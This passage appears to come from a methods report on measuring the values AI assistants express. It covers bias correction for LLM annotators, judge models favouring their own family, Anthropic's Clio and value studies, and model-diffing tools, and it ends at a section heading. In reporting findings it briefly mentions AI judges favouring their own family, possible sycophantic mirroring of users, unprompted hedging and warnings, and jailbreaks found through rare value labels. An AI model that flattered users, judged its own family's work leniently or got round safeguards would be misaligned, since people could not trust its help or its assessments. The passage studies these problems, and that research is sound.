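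Responses can be sampled with unequal probabilities, which helps when a value is rare. Suppose the annotator labelled 800 of B's 10,000 responses as containing advice about the husband. A random sample of 400 responses would contain only about 14 true cases. The researcher could instead check 200 of the 800 labelled responses and 200 of the other 9,200. If 80 of the checked labels are right and the annotator missed one case among the other 200 responses, the simplest weighted estimate is $80 \times 4 + 1 \times 46 = 366$ true cases, or 3.7%. This estimate is still quite uncertain because the single missed case counts for 46 responses. Checking only the labelled responses would not have found any missed cases.

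In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on real data with 100 expert labels. For a set of texts about misinformation, the model's labels were 78% accurate and gave a rate that was off by nine percentage points. DSL removed almost all of this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxic language, where the model's labels were only 57% accurate, DSL barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

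Later tests gave mixed results. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and prediction-powered inference on four datasets. On average, both methods came closer than a small expert-labelled sample to the results from a full set of expert labels. DSL usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on one dataset it did worse than the small sample. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

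Baumann and colleagues found less benefit from corrections. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the hypotheses with no real difference behind them were significant. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised that figure to 30–38%. DSL and a related method brought it back down, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower than for any method that used model labels.

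These results conflict less than they seem. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how close the estimates were to the reference, while Baumann and colleagues counted whether each result was significant. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth and still leave an interval that includes zero. The uncorrected mixture also finds more real differences partly because its intervals are too narrow, and those narrow intervals are also why it finds so many false ones.

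A correction is worth trying in a comparison of assistants A and B if the annotator is accurate and there are several hundred human labels for each assistant. If the annotator is poor or there are very few labels, reporting the human labels alone is better, although the interval will be wide.

### Annotators that favour their own family

Annotators may also be biased towards some models. In the study of value conflicts, GPT-4o scored responses from both GPT models and their competitors, so it could have favoured the GPT models.

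Awuni and colleagues tested for this with four families of openly available models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total. The responses from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge assessed its own responses.

To measure how much a judge favours its own model family, it is fairer to compare its verdicts on that family's responses with other judges' verdicts on them. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 16 points more support than it gave other families' responses, but Qwen's responses were also the strongest overall. They won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen judged them and 54.4% when the other three judges did, counting ties as half a win, so the favouritism was 7.6 points. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by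 between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Taking human preferences into account did not reduce the effect.

Familiarity may partly explain why the judges favoured their own family's responses. On average, they assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability in their own family's responses as in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused it.

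Other studies suggest that the effect varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the quality justified. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% less favourable to its own.

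All three studies measured which responses a judge prefers, not which values it labels in them. A judge that prefers familiar writing might also label it as benevolent more often, but that needs testing. To test it, the researcher can have several annotators label the same responses from A and B, then check whether each annotator labels a value more often in its own family's responses than the other annotators do.

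Using annotators from several model families is also a partial remedy. The families should have equal weight, because in Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A panel can still be wrong when its members make the same mistake.

Hiding the models' names is worth doing but probably not enough, because annotators may still recognise a model by its phrasing. If annotators compare pairs of responses, they should also see each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues' judges switched their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed.

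Human checks are the best protection, provided that they cover every model and language separately. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared human and model labels on Bengali social media posts. The models missed 80% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of the 35 they had marked as sarcastic, usually choosing a default such as "no" or "neutral". The samples are small, and sarcasm is difficult in any language. Still, an annotator with much lower recall in Bengali than in English could make an assistant seem to express fewer values in Bengali, even if it expressed them equally often in both languages.

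### When human coders disagree

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but careful coders can disagree. Suppose a response includes the sentence "You'd never forgive yourself if he lost his flat," where "he" is the user's brother. One coder might label this as family duty because the user would feel responsible for her brother, while another might label it as only an appeal to her feelings because it could also apply to a close friend.

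It helps to have the coders explain a sample of their disagreements before anyone settles them. Some will be slips, which the coder can correct. Others will come from a gap in the codebook, such as no rule for obligations that a response only implies. The researcher should then add a rule and have the coders and the LLM annotator label the responses again. If both readings are still reasonable, the researcher should keep both labels.

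Dropping disputed responses is a poor solution, because they may be more common for one assistant than the other. Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed to have clear answers to test against. In the lending corpus, the same step could remove many of A's responses if A tends to imply obligations and B tends to state its reasons plainly.

The researcher can instead repeat the comparison with each coder's labels. Suppose one coder finds family duty in 28% of A's responses and 16% of B's, and the other finds it in 20% and 9%. A leads by 12 points with the first coder's labels and 11 with the second's, so the gap is similar even though the coders disagree about how common the value is. Prediction-powered inference also works with fractional labels. If one of two coders sees family duty in a response, its human label can be 0.5, and the corrected estimate is then the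 average share of coders who would see the value in a response.

Some studies need a single label for every response. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines the correct label as the one that an agreed review procedure would give, rather than as an objective fact. Two coders label every response in the human-checked sample, and an expert reviews a random subset and decides the label for each. The expert can review a larger share of the responses the coders disagree on, but must also review some they agree on, since both coders can make the same mistake. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the automated annotator's labels.

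In tests on artificial data and Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information. It cannot correct the expert's own assumptions. An expert from a family where siblings routinely lend each other money might read A's advice as ordinary kindness and never apply the label for family duty. For this reason, it is worth having experts with different backgrounds review some of the same responses.

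## Measuring values in real conversations with Claude

Anthropic's two main studies of the values Claude expresses to its users cover more than 600,000 real conversations. Because those conversations are private, Claude read them and the researchers saw only totals and summaries. This makes the studies' labels very hard to check, since a human checker would need to read the responses.

### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced the tool that makes such studies possible. It works in four steps.

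1. A model answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user brought. Each question is called a facet.
2. For open-ended facets, the software embeds the answers and groups them with k-means.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, with help from a model.

Clio prompts the model to leave out private information when it summarises conversations and describes clusters. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes any remaining description that includes private details. Formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to free text, so the team tested the system instead. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

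Tamkin and colleagues also tested accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure doesn't carry over to values, because labelling a value requires Claude to judge a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests covered only conversation topics and should not be cited in support of facets that require Claude to make such judgements.

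The same appendix describes other problems. If Claude has to answer a question about every conversation, it will do so even when there is little evidence. In a hypothetical example, the facet is users' attitudes to running, and Claude decides that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Cluster descriptions also tend to be uncharitable, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The appendix recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

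By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic reported that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Its own teams reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

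Clio's minimum cluster size also hides rare behaviour. For example, if Claude advised only a few users to hide a loan from their husbands, that advice would not appear in Clio's output.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts during one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses in 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each conversation called for. The scale had four levels, from questions like the chemical formula for photosynthesis to questions like whether to leave a technology job for a rural homestead. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the top two levels.

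Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values that the assistant expressed in each conversation, using one to four words for each. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values, promoted values through its own choices, added new considerations or redirected the request. It found an average of 4.0 values per conversation, and no values in 1.4% of conversations. Clio then removed labels that occurred in only one or a few conversations, which left 3,307 different values.

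The researchers used embeddings, k-means and a language model to sort these labels into 266 groups, then into 26 larger ones, and finally into five. They edited the groups' names and descriptions by hand. They chose the number five in advance, so it is not a finding about Claude.

| Group | Share of all value mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Resourcefulness, economic growth |
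| Epistemic | 22.2% | Foresight, conciseness |
| Social | 21.4% | Forgiveness, commitment to family |
| Protective | 13.9% | Anti-corruption, institutional transparency |
| Personal | 11.1% | Hope, personal autonomy |

This scheme would distinguish the two assistants in the lending example quite well. Assistant A's appeals to family would probably count as "commitment to family", a social value, and B's reminders that the user may say no as "personal autonomy", a personal value.

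The five most common labels were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Together they account for about 95 of the roughly 400 value mentions per 100 conversations, or nearly 24%. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 124 of the 308,210 conversations (less than 0.04%).

Most of the common labels describe competent service more than a moral outlook. In one example from WildChat, a user wants shorter titles for products such as fake cream cakes for window displays. The filter classified this conversation as subjective, and the extraction prompt returned "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". A stricter prompt, limited to values the assistant stated outright, returned none.

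Huang and colleagues considered removing this baseline helpfulness but kept it because it makes up so much of what Claude expresses. That decision is reasonable, but it means the main frequencies mostly reflect Claude's ordinary helpfulness. Values such as intellectual honesty (2.6% of conversations) and harm prevention (0.9%) were much more prominent with the stricter prompt. The values Claude appears to express most therefore depend a good deal on whether the prompt counts those it only demonstrates.

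The rare labels "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations and tended to cluster around particular tasks. This helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), which they passed to Anthropic's safety teams.

### Support for users' values and resistance to them

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how the assistant responded to the user's own values.

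| Response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

Claude supported the user's values in nearly 43% of all subjective conversations. If the last row is left out, the figures are about 66% for support and 8% for resistance. Strong resistance was most typical when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", often while asking for harmful or explicit content. The prompt counted any refusal as strong resistance, so this category partly measures how often Claude refuses.

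By this measure, 64.3% of conversations contained values from the user, but by another measure in the same study, only 45.1% did. The difference, about 59,000 conversations, comes from the prompts. The prompt for the lower figure was used to list users' values and, to protect their privacy, included only values they had stated directly. The prompt for the higher figure was used to classify Claude's response and began by asking what values the user "expresses or strongly implies". Either definition is defensible, but a reader who saw only one percentage could easily miss that it depends on the prompt.

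Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive conversations where the user displayed one, but in 1.2% of conversations with strong resistance. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). These percentages are not enough to tell, because the method did not record whether Claude or the user raised a value first. The extraction prompt also included an explicit instruction to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values, which made it likely that some mirroring would be found.

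Clio also limited the mirroring analysis because by default it could relate only two attributes at a time. The researchers could compare users' values with Claude's values, or Claude's values with its type of response, but not all three at once. So they had to draw a new sample of 1.5 million conversations, sort it by type of response, and extract the values separately within each type.

### Which values go with which tasks

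Helpfulness is common in almost every kind of conversation, so a count of the values in relationship advice would reveal little about what is distinctive of relationship advice. Huang and colleagues used adjusted residuals, which compare how often a value and a task occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}\,(1 - p_{i\cdot})(1 - p_{\cdot j})}}$$

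Here $O_{ij}$ is the observed number of times value $i$ and task $j$ occur together, $E_{ij}$ is the expected number, $p_{i\cdot}$ is the share of observations with value $i$, and $p_{\cdot j}$ is the share with task $j$.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations are about lending money to relatives and 200 express "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about $500 \times 200 / 10{,}000 = 10$ conversations would have both. If 60 do, the residual is

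$$r = \frac{60 - 10}{\sqrt{10 \times 0.98 \times 0.95}} = 16.4$$

When a value and a task are unrelated, the residual lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. With 3,307 values tested for one task, about 165 would fall outside that range by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. This raised the threshold from about 2 to 4.33.

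Many of the associations that passed are unsurprising. "Historical accuracy" was associated with controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" with science fiction. Others show more about how Claude handles a request. For example, "safety first" was distinctive of marketing for beauty products. The odds of "responsible gambling" appearing were 490 times higher when Claude mildly resisted a user's values than when it responded in any other way.

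A larger residual does not reliably mean a stronger association, although Huang and colleagues also read residuals this way, taking "historical accuracy" (24.55) to be tied more closely to its task than "creative collaboration" (20.73) is. Suppose that a common value appears in 5,000 of 10,000 conversations, a common task appears in 2,000, and both appear in 1,330, where chance predicts 1,000. The residual is 16.5, slightly higher than the 16.4 in the lending example, but the value and the task occur together only a third more often than chance predicts, compared with six times as often in the lending example. Residuals also grow with the sample. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, the lending example's residual would rise from 16.4 to 51.8.

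A large residual is strong evidence that some association exists. To show how strong the association is, a researcher should also report the ratio of observed to expected cases.

### What the human check covered

Six reviewers checked the extraction prompts on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the output in 98.8% of cases for Claude's values, 93.8% for users' values and 90.0% for the type of response.

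The reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then read the model's list and its reasoning and judged whether the list covered similar values without inferring too much or too little. They did not label the conversations independently, and it is much easier to accept "helpfulness, clarity" as a fair description than to arrive at the same words unprompted. The check also gives no recall or specificity for individual values, so nobody can use it to correct the frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

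For rare values the check provides almost no information. If a value appears in 0.01% of conversations, the chance that a random sample of 80 contains even one example is

$$1 - 0.9999^{80} \approx 0.8\%$$

Reviewers had about a 3% chance of seeing an example of a value that appears in 0.04% of conversations, and three quarters of the values are rarer than that. For a 50% chance of seeing a value that appears in 0.01% of conversations, they would need to read about 6,900 conversations. The 98.8% figure therefore mostly reflects common labels such as helpfulness, and reviewers left the rarer, more surprising labels largely unchecked.

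The privacy rules forbid researchers from picking out conversations with a rare label and reading them, which would be the obvious way to check such labels. Researchers could still do this with public conversations or ones that volunteers agree to share. It would show how many of the "amorality" labels are wrong, but not how many cases the model failed to label.

### Values in text written on request

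The reviewers also had trouble with requests for content. If a user asks Claude to write a prayer, religious devotion guides what Claude writes, so it fits the paper's definition of an AI value. But it would be odd to conclude that Claude is devout. Huang and colleagues suggest that writing the prayer implies some level of acceptance, since Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with, but Claude can be willing to write something without endorsing it.

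The reviewers found this distinction easier to draw in short stories than in marketing copy and other text meant for real-world use. The classifier of response types had a related problem. When users asked for persuasive posts, it often labelled Claude's response as strong support, because the task was to make the user's case as compelling as possible.

The main frequencies mix values that users requested with values that Claude volunteered, because the main prompt had no rule for excluding the requested ones. The researchers' stricter prompt partly addressed this by telling the model to ignore text that was only "as values-laden as it has to be" to follow the user's directions. Recording the source of each value, as in the codebook entry for family duty, would also help.

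This mixture matters for comparisons between models, because people use each one for different tasks. Huang and colleagues describe Claude 3 Opus as more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models. It strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of subjective conversations, compared with about 28% for each Sonnet model, and strongly resisted them more often too. But the two most common tasks in the Opus sample were academic papers (17.2%) and creative writing (15.3%), where much of the text expresses whatever the user wants.

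The researchers repeated the comparison within two kinds of task and concluded that the difference persisted, but their figures for strong resistance show the opposite.

| Strong resistance | Mixed sample (91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

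Opus resisted users about three to five times as often as the other models overall, but less often than they did in both creative writing and software development. Most of the overall gap in resistance could therefore come from what people asked Opus to do. Strong support was more common for Opus in creative writing (58.7%, compared with 40.2% and 37.2%) but not in software development. The Opus sample, with 9,218 subjective conversations, was much smaller than the others.

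### Reducing 339 values to four axes

In July 2026, Anthropic published a second study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, which controls for some of these differences. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations with subjective tasks, and Claude marked whether each of the 339 values was present in each conversation.

The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language, across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Each language therefore makes up about 5% of the sample regardless of how many people use it, so averages across the whole sample do not describe Claude's ordinary traffic.

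The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together. Responses that Claude labelled as warm were often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous and accurate. Dimensionality reduction uses patterns like this to replace a long list of labels with a few numbers. A conversation's position on an axis is typically a weighted sum,

$$s_c = \sum_{v=1}^{339} w_v\,(x_{c,v} - \bar{x}_v)$$

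where $x_{c,v}$ is 1 if conversation $c$ expresses value $v$ and 0 if it does not, $\bar{x}_v$ is the share of all conversations that express the value, and $w_v$ is the value's weight. In principal component analysis, a common version of the method, the software chooses the weights so that the first axis captures as much of the variation between conversations as possible. The second axis captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

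A position near the middle of an axis can mean that a conversation has a balance of values from both ends or none of them. For example, an axis might have only four values, each of which appears in half of all conversations. Warmth and encouragement have weights of 0.5, and rigour and accuracy have weights of −0.5. A conversation with only warmth and encouragement scores 1, while a conversation with all four values or none of them scores 0.

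Anthropic named its four axes after the values with the largest weights.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
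| Candour vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

The names simplify the axes, since some values belong to more than one axis. "Respect for preferences" is also among the main values at the brevity end, and "transparency" belongs to both candour and rigour. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth tended to come with less rigour, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

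Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder, this is the variation left after Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. If the 339 labels had been unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would have captured only about 4/339, or 1.2%, so the axes reflect real patterns in the labels. But the other 85% lies outside them, so two models could have identical positions on all four axes and still differ in how often family duty appears in their responses.

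Some of the patterns may also come from the annotator. "Warmth", "positivity" and "encouragement" are close in meaning, and a model that has just marked one may be more likely to mark the others. Having people label the same text for a few of these values, with each person assigned only one, would show how much of the correlation remains.

### How different the models are

Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations and expressed each average in standard deviations from the overall mean. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward deference, so they were 0.38 apart. Opus 4.7 often warned users about risks without being asked, while Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to affirm their ideas.

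To see how large that gap is, imagine drawing one conversation at random from each model. If positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both models, the probability that the Opus 4.7 conversation is the more cautious one is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.61$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With no difference between the models, the probability would be 50%. In about 39 of every 100 such pairs, then, Sonnet 4.6 would be the more cautious. The real distribution may not be normal, since the positions come from yes-or-no labels, but the figure gives a fair idea of the scale.

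| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Probability for a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 more cautious than Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 61% |
| Opus 4.7 further toward depth than Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 warmer than Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 58% |

Anthropic calls the differences small relative to the variation across conversations, but "structured and detectable". They are easy to detect with this much data. Each model has about 100,000 conversations, so the standard error of a gap between two models would be around 0.004 if the conversations were independent. A gap of 0.38 could matter to a company that serves millions of people, but it would be a poor predictor of what one user will see in one conversation.

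Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 leans the most toward rigour does not fit the numbers. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17 toward warmth and Opus 4.6 is 0.10 toward rigour. With samples of equal size, the three averages should sum to zero, which would put Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 toward rigour, slightly behind Opus 4.6. The gap between the two Opus models is tiny either way.

The controls make the comparison fairer than the earlier study's. In effect, they compare conversations with similar tasks, topics and user values, so Opus 4.7 should not look cautious merely because more people ask it about medicine. They can't account for every difference between users, such as how much is at stake. Controlling for users' values may also hide part of a real difference, because users react to what Claude writes. If a warning from Opus 4.7 prompts a user to say that she cares about safety, the analysis may attribute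 some of the caution to her. Early results from a University of Oxford study hosted by Anthropic show that Claude's warmth and users' positive feelings tend to appear together, and each could plausibly influence the other.

### Differences between languages

Claude's responses varied most across languages in warmth versus rigour and in candour versus execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, through polite language, humour and affirmation. It leaned most toward rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic notes that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good the plan is.

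At least two things could produce such a result without any difference in values. Polite formulas are routine in some languages, and an annotator might label them as warmth even when a native speaker would barely notice them. The annotator might also recognise rigour more readily in English.

Anthropic translated 800 conversations into eight languages to look for biases of this kind, The Decoder reports. A translated conversation should receive the same labels as the original, so if the Hindi version of an English conversation gains a label for warmth, the fault probably lies with the annotator or the translation. But a translation from English tends to keep the habits of English conversation. It may lack the courtesies that a Hindi speaker and Claude would use with each other, which are the phrases that could mislead the annotator. The eight languages are also fewer than half of the 20 in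 the study. Anthropic does not rule out remaining biases.

A better test would have native speakers of Hindi, Arabic, English and Russian label conversations in their own languages. They might still disagree about what counts as warm, but that would be useful to know, because Anthropic has not decided how much of the variation is desirable. Some of it could come from Claude adapting to local norms, and some from training data that is scarcer in certain languages or contains more of certain kinds of writing. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

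### Claude as the judge of Claude

In both studies, Claude models labelled the responses of Claude models. According to The Decoder, the annotator in the second study was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared. Model annotators can favour text from their own model family, and this bias could affect the three models unequally if Sonnet 4.6 is most familiar with its own phrasing. Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about the first study, since Claude's training emphasises helpfulness and may bias it towards labelling responses as helpful. They add that Claude may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own responses. Testing this would require a comparison with other annotators.

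Anthropic also supports the second study's findings by pointing out that the profiles match the models' reputations. Users have said that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic's launch post described Sonnet 4.6 as warm. The match is mildly reassuring, because a method that found Sonnet 4.6 cold would be suspect. But as The Decoder notes, it is not an independent check, because some of the descriptions come from Anthropic itself. The annotator and the users may also be responding to the same surface features, such as jokes and exclamation marks.

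Anthropic uses the labels to describe normative patterns in responses and, The Decoder reports, explicitly does not attribute values to Claude as an agent. The study does not show what caused the differences between models or how they affect users, and Anthropic lists both as open questions.

A follow-up experiment could avoid several of these problems without using private data. Researchers could take opening messages from WildChat, send each one to all three models, and have annotators from several companies label the responses, with people checking a random sample. Every model would get the same requests, and readers could check any label against the response. However, public prompts are less typical of how people use Claude, and single messages leave out the rest of the conversation.

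## Finding unexpected differences between models

Anthropic's comparison of three Claude models used a fixed list of 339 values, so it could not find differences outside that list. Researchers can look for such differences with model diffing. They give two models the same prompts, use software to propose possible differences in plain language, and test each proposal on responses held back for that purpose.

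The software might propose that assistant A suggests lending only part of the money more often than assistant B does, a difference few researchers would have thought to put in a codebook. To test this, a judge, usually another language model, reads new pairs of responses without knowing which assistant wrote which, and picks the one in each pair that better fits the description. If the judge usually picks A's response, the difference is probably real, but it may be trivial. Much of what these methods find concerns headings, tables and closing pleasantries rather than values.

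### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for finding unexpected differences between models. It defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ, such as from formal to friendly, and searches for vibes in four steps.

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of responses, five pairs at a time, and lists axes on which the two models differ. The most common ones go forward.
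2. **Judge.** Two cheaper models decide which response in each pair ranks higher on each vibe. They see every pair in both orders, and a judge whose answer depends on the order counts as having called a tie.
3. **Filter.** The software drops vibes on which the judges barely agree (a kappa below 0.2) or which hardly separate the models.
4. **Repeat.** A simple classifier uses the remaining vibes to guess which model wrote which response. A language model then looks for new vibes in the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

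The third step uses a separability score. Each pair counts as 1 if the first model ranks higher, −1 if the second does and 0 if they tie, and the score is the average. If A is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs, B is friendlier in 30 and they tie in 20, the score is 0.2. The minimum score of 0.05 is lenient, because with 500 pairs and no ties, a vibe on which the models did not differ would score at least that far from zero by chance about a quarter of the time.

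Dunlap and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena conversations, comparing Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On held-out pairs, the vibes correctly predicted which model wrote which response 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a ready-made list of ten common differences. The vibes predicted which response users preferred only 61% of the time, about as well as the list.

Most of the vibes were stylistic. Llama was friendlier and funnier, gave more examples, and used more bold and italic text. It also commented less on ethics and was more willing to discuss sensitive topics. These last two are closer to differences in values, although two models can have the same values and still differ in how often they comment on ethics.

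The method can miss differences that the proposing model has trouble detecting. When Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones, VibeCheck recovered most of the differences that human annotators had described earlier, but missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that it sticks closely to the literal question. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o, the proposing model, overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models in general. They also report that the cheap judge models are often wrong and that repeated runs can produce different vibes.

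### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

Jiang and colleagues start with tens of thousands of candidate properties instead of asking a model what it notices. The properties come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive on any given text. The SAE takes the model's list of activations at each word or word fragment, $x$, converts it into a longer list $a$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

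$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each number. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ and most entries in $a$ are zero. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels a feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not.

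The SAE belongs to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which can process text from any source, so researchers don't need access to the internals of the models they are comparing. For each response, the method records the highest activation of each of the SAE's 65,536 features. It then calculates the percentage of each model's responses in which each feature is active. If a feature for family obligation is active in 34% of model A's responses and 12% of model B's, the difference is 22 percentage points. A language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses for a judge to check.

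The researchers tested whether this method recovers known differences, using film descriptions sorted by genre and 500 chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 graded how well the top five features matched the right answer (1 for a match, 0.5 for something related, 0 for neither). For the casual tone, the top feature was slang and informal speech, a clear match. For the imaginative tone, it was groups of people gathering to tell stories, which scored 0. The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. Asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, so these results are no reason to prefer the SAE.

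The SAE did better at finding properties that occur together. The researchers hid ten odd texts, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE found the odd combinations, while a language model's success depended on the order of the texts. The same search showed that, in the training data of a model called Tulu 3, responses to maths prompts often contained "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu 3 had picked up the phrase, which it even used on some coding questions. This is a verbal habit, but the same search could find a value that a model expresses only for certain users.

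### Grok-4 and the cost claim

In their largest comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to ten leading models of 2025 to find what set Grok-4 apart. Grok-4 ended with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next most frequent model to do so, and asked for more context 46 points more often. It also said it might have misread the request 19 points more often than any other model. In one riddle about eggs in a carton, the user asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle never mentions a basket, answered two possible readings and invited the user to clarify.

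Offering more help is mostly a matter of style. Checking what users meant could reflect respect for their wishes, but a trained habit of ending with "let me know" would raise the same counts. The SAE was not essential for the larger finding, the closing invitation, since a pipeline that used a language model to list differences and then clustered them found the same 46-point gap.

The researchers report that the SAE method uses two to eight times fewer tokens (words and word fragments) in total to generate hypotheses than a language model alone. In the ten-model comparisons, it used 3.5 million tokens, while the two language-model pipelines used 25.3 and 27.5 million. With only two models to compare, it used about half as many tokens as a language model alone. Most of the saving comes from the reader model processing each response only once, however many comparisons follow. The count weights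 Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash tokens equally, so the saving in money could be larger or smaller.

A search over so many features will also find some differences by chance. The method keeps features whose frequencies differ by more than three percentage points. With 1,000 independent responses from each of two identical models, a feature present in 10% of responses would differ by that much about 2.5% of the time. If 10,000 features were that common, about 250 would pass. The judge then checks the hypotheses on the same responses, so this check may not remove the chance differences. A gap of 46 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers also list gaps between one and two points as valid.

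### Clusters and topics built from features

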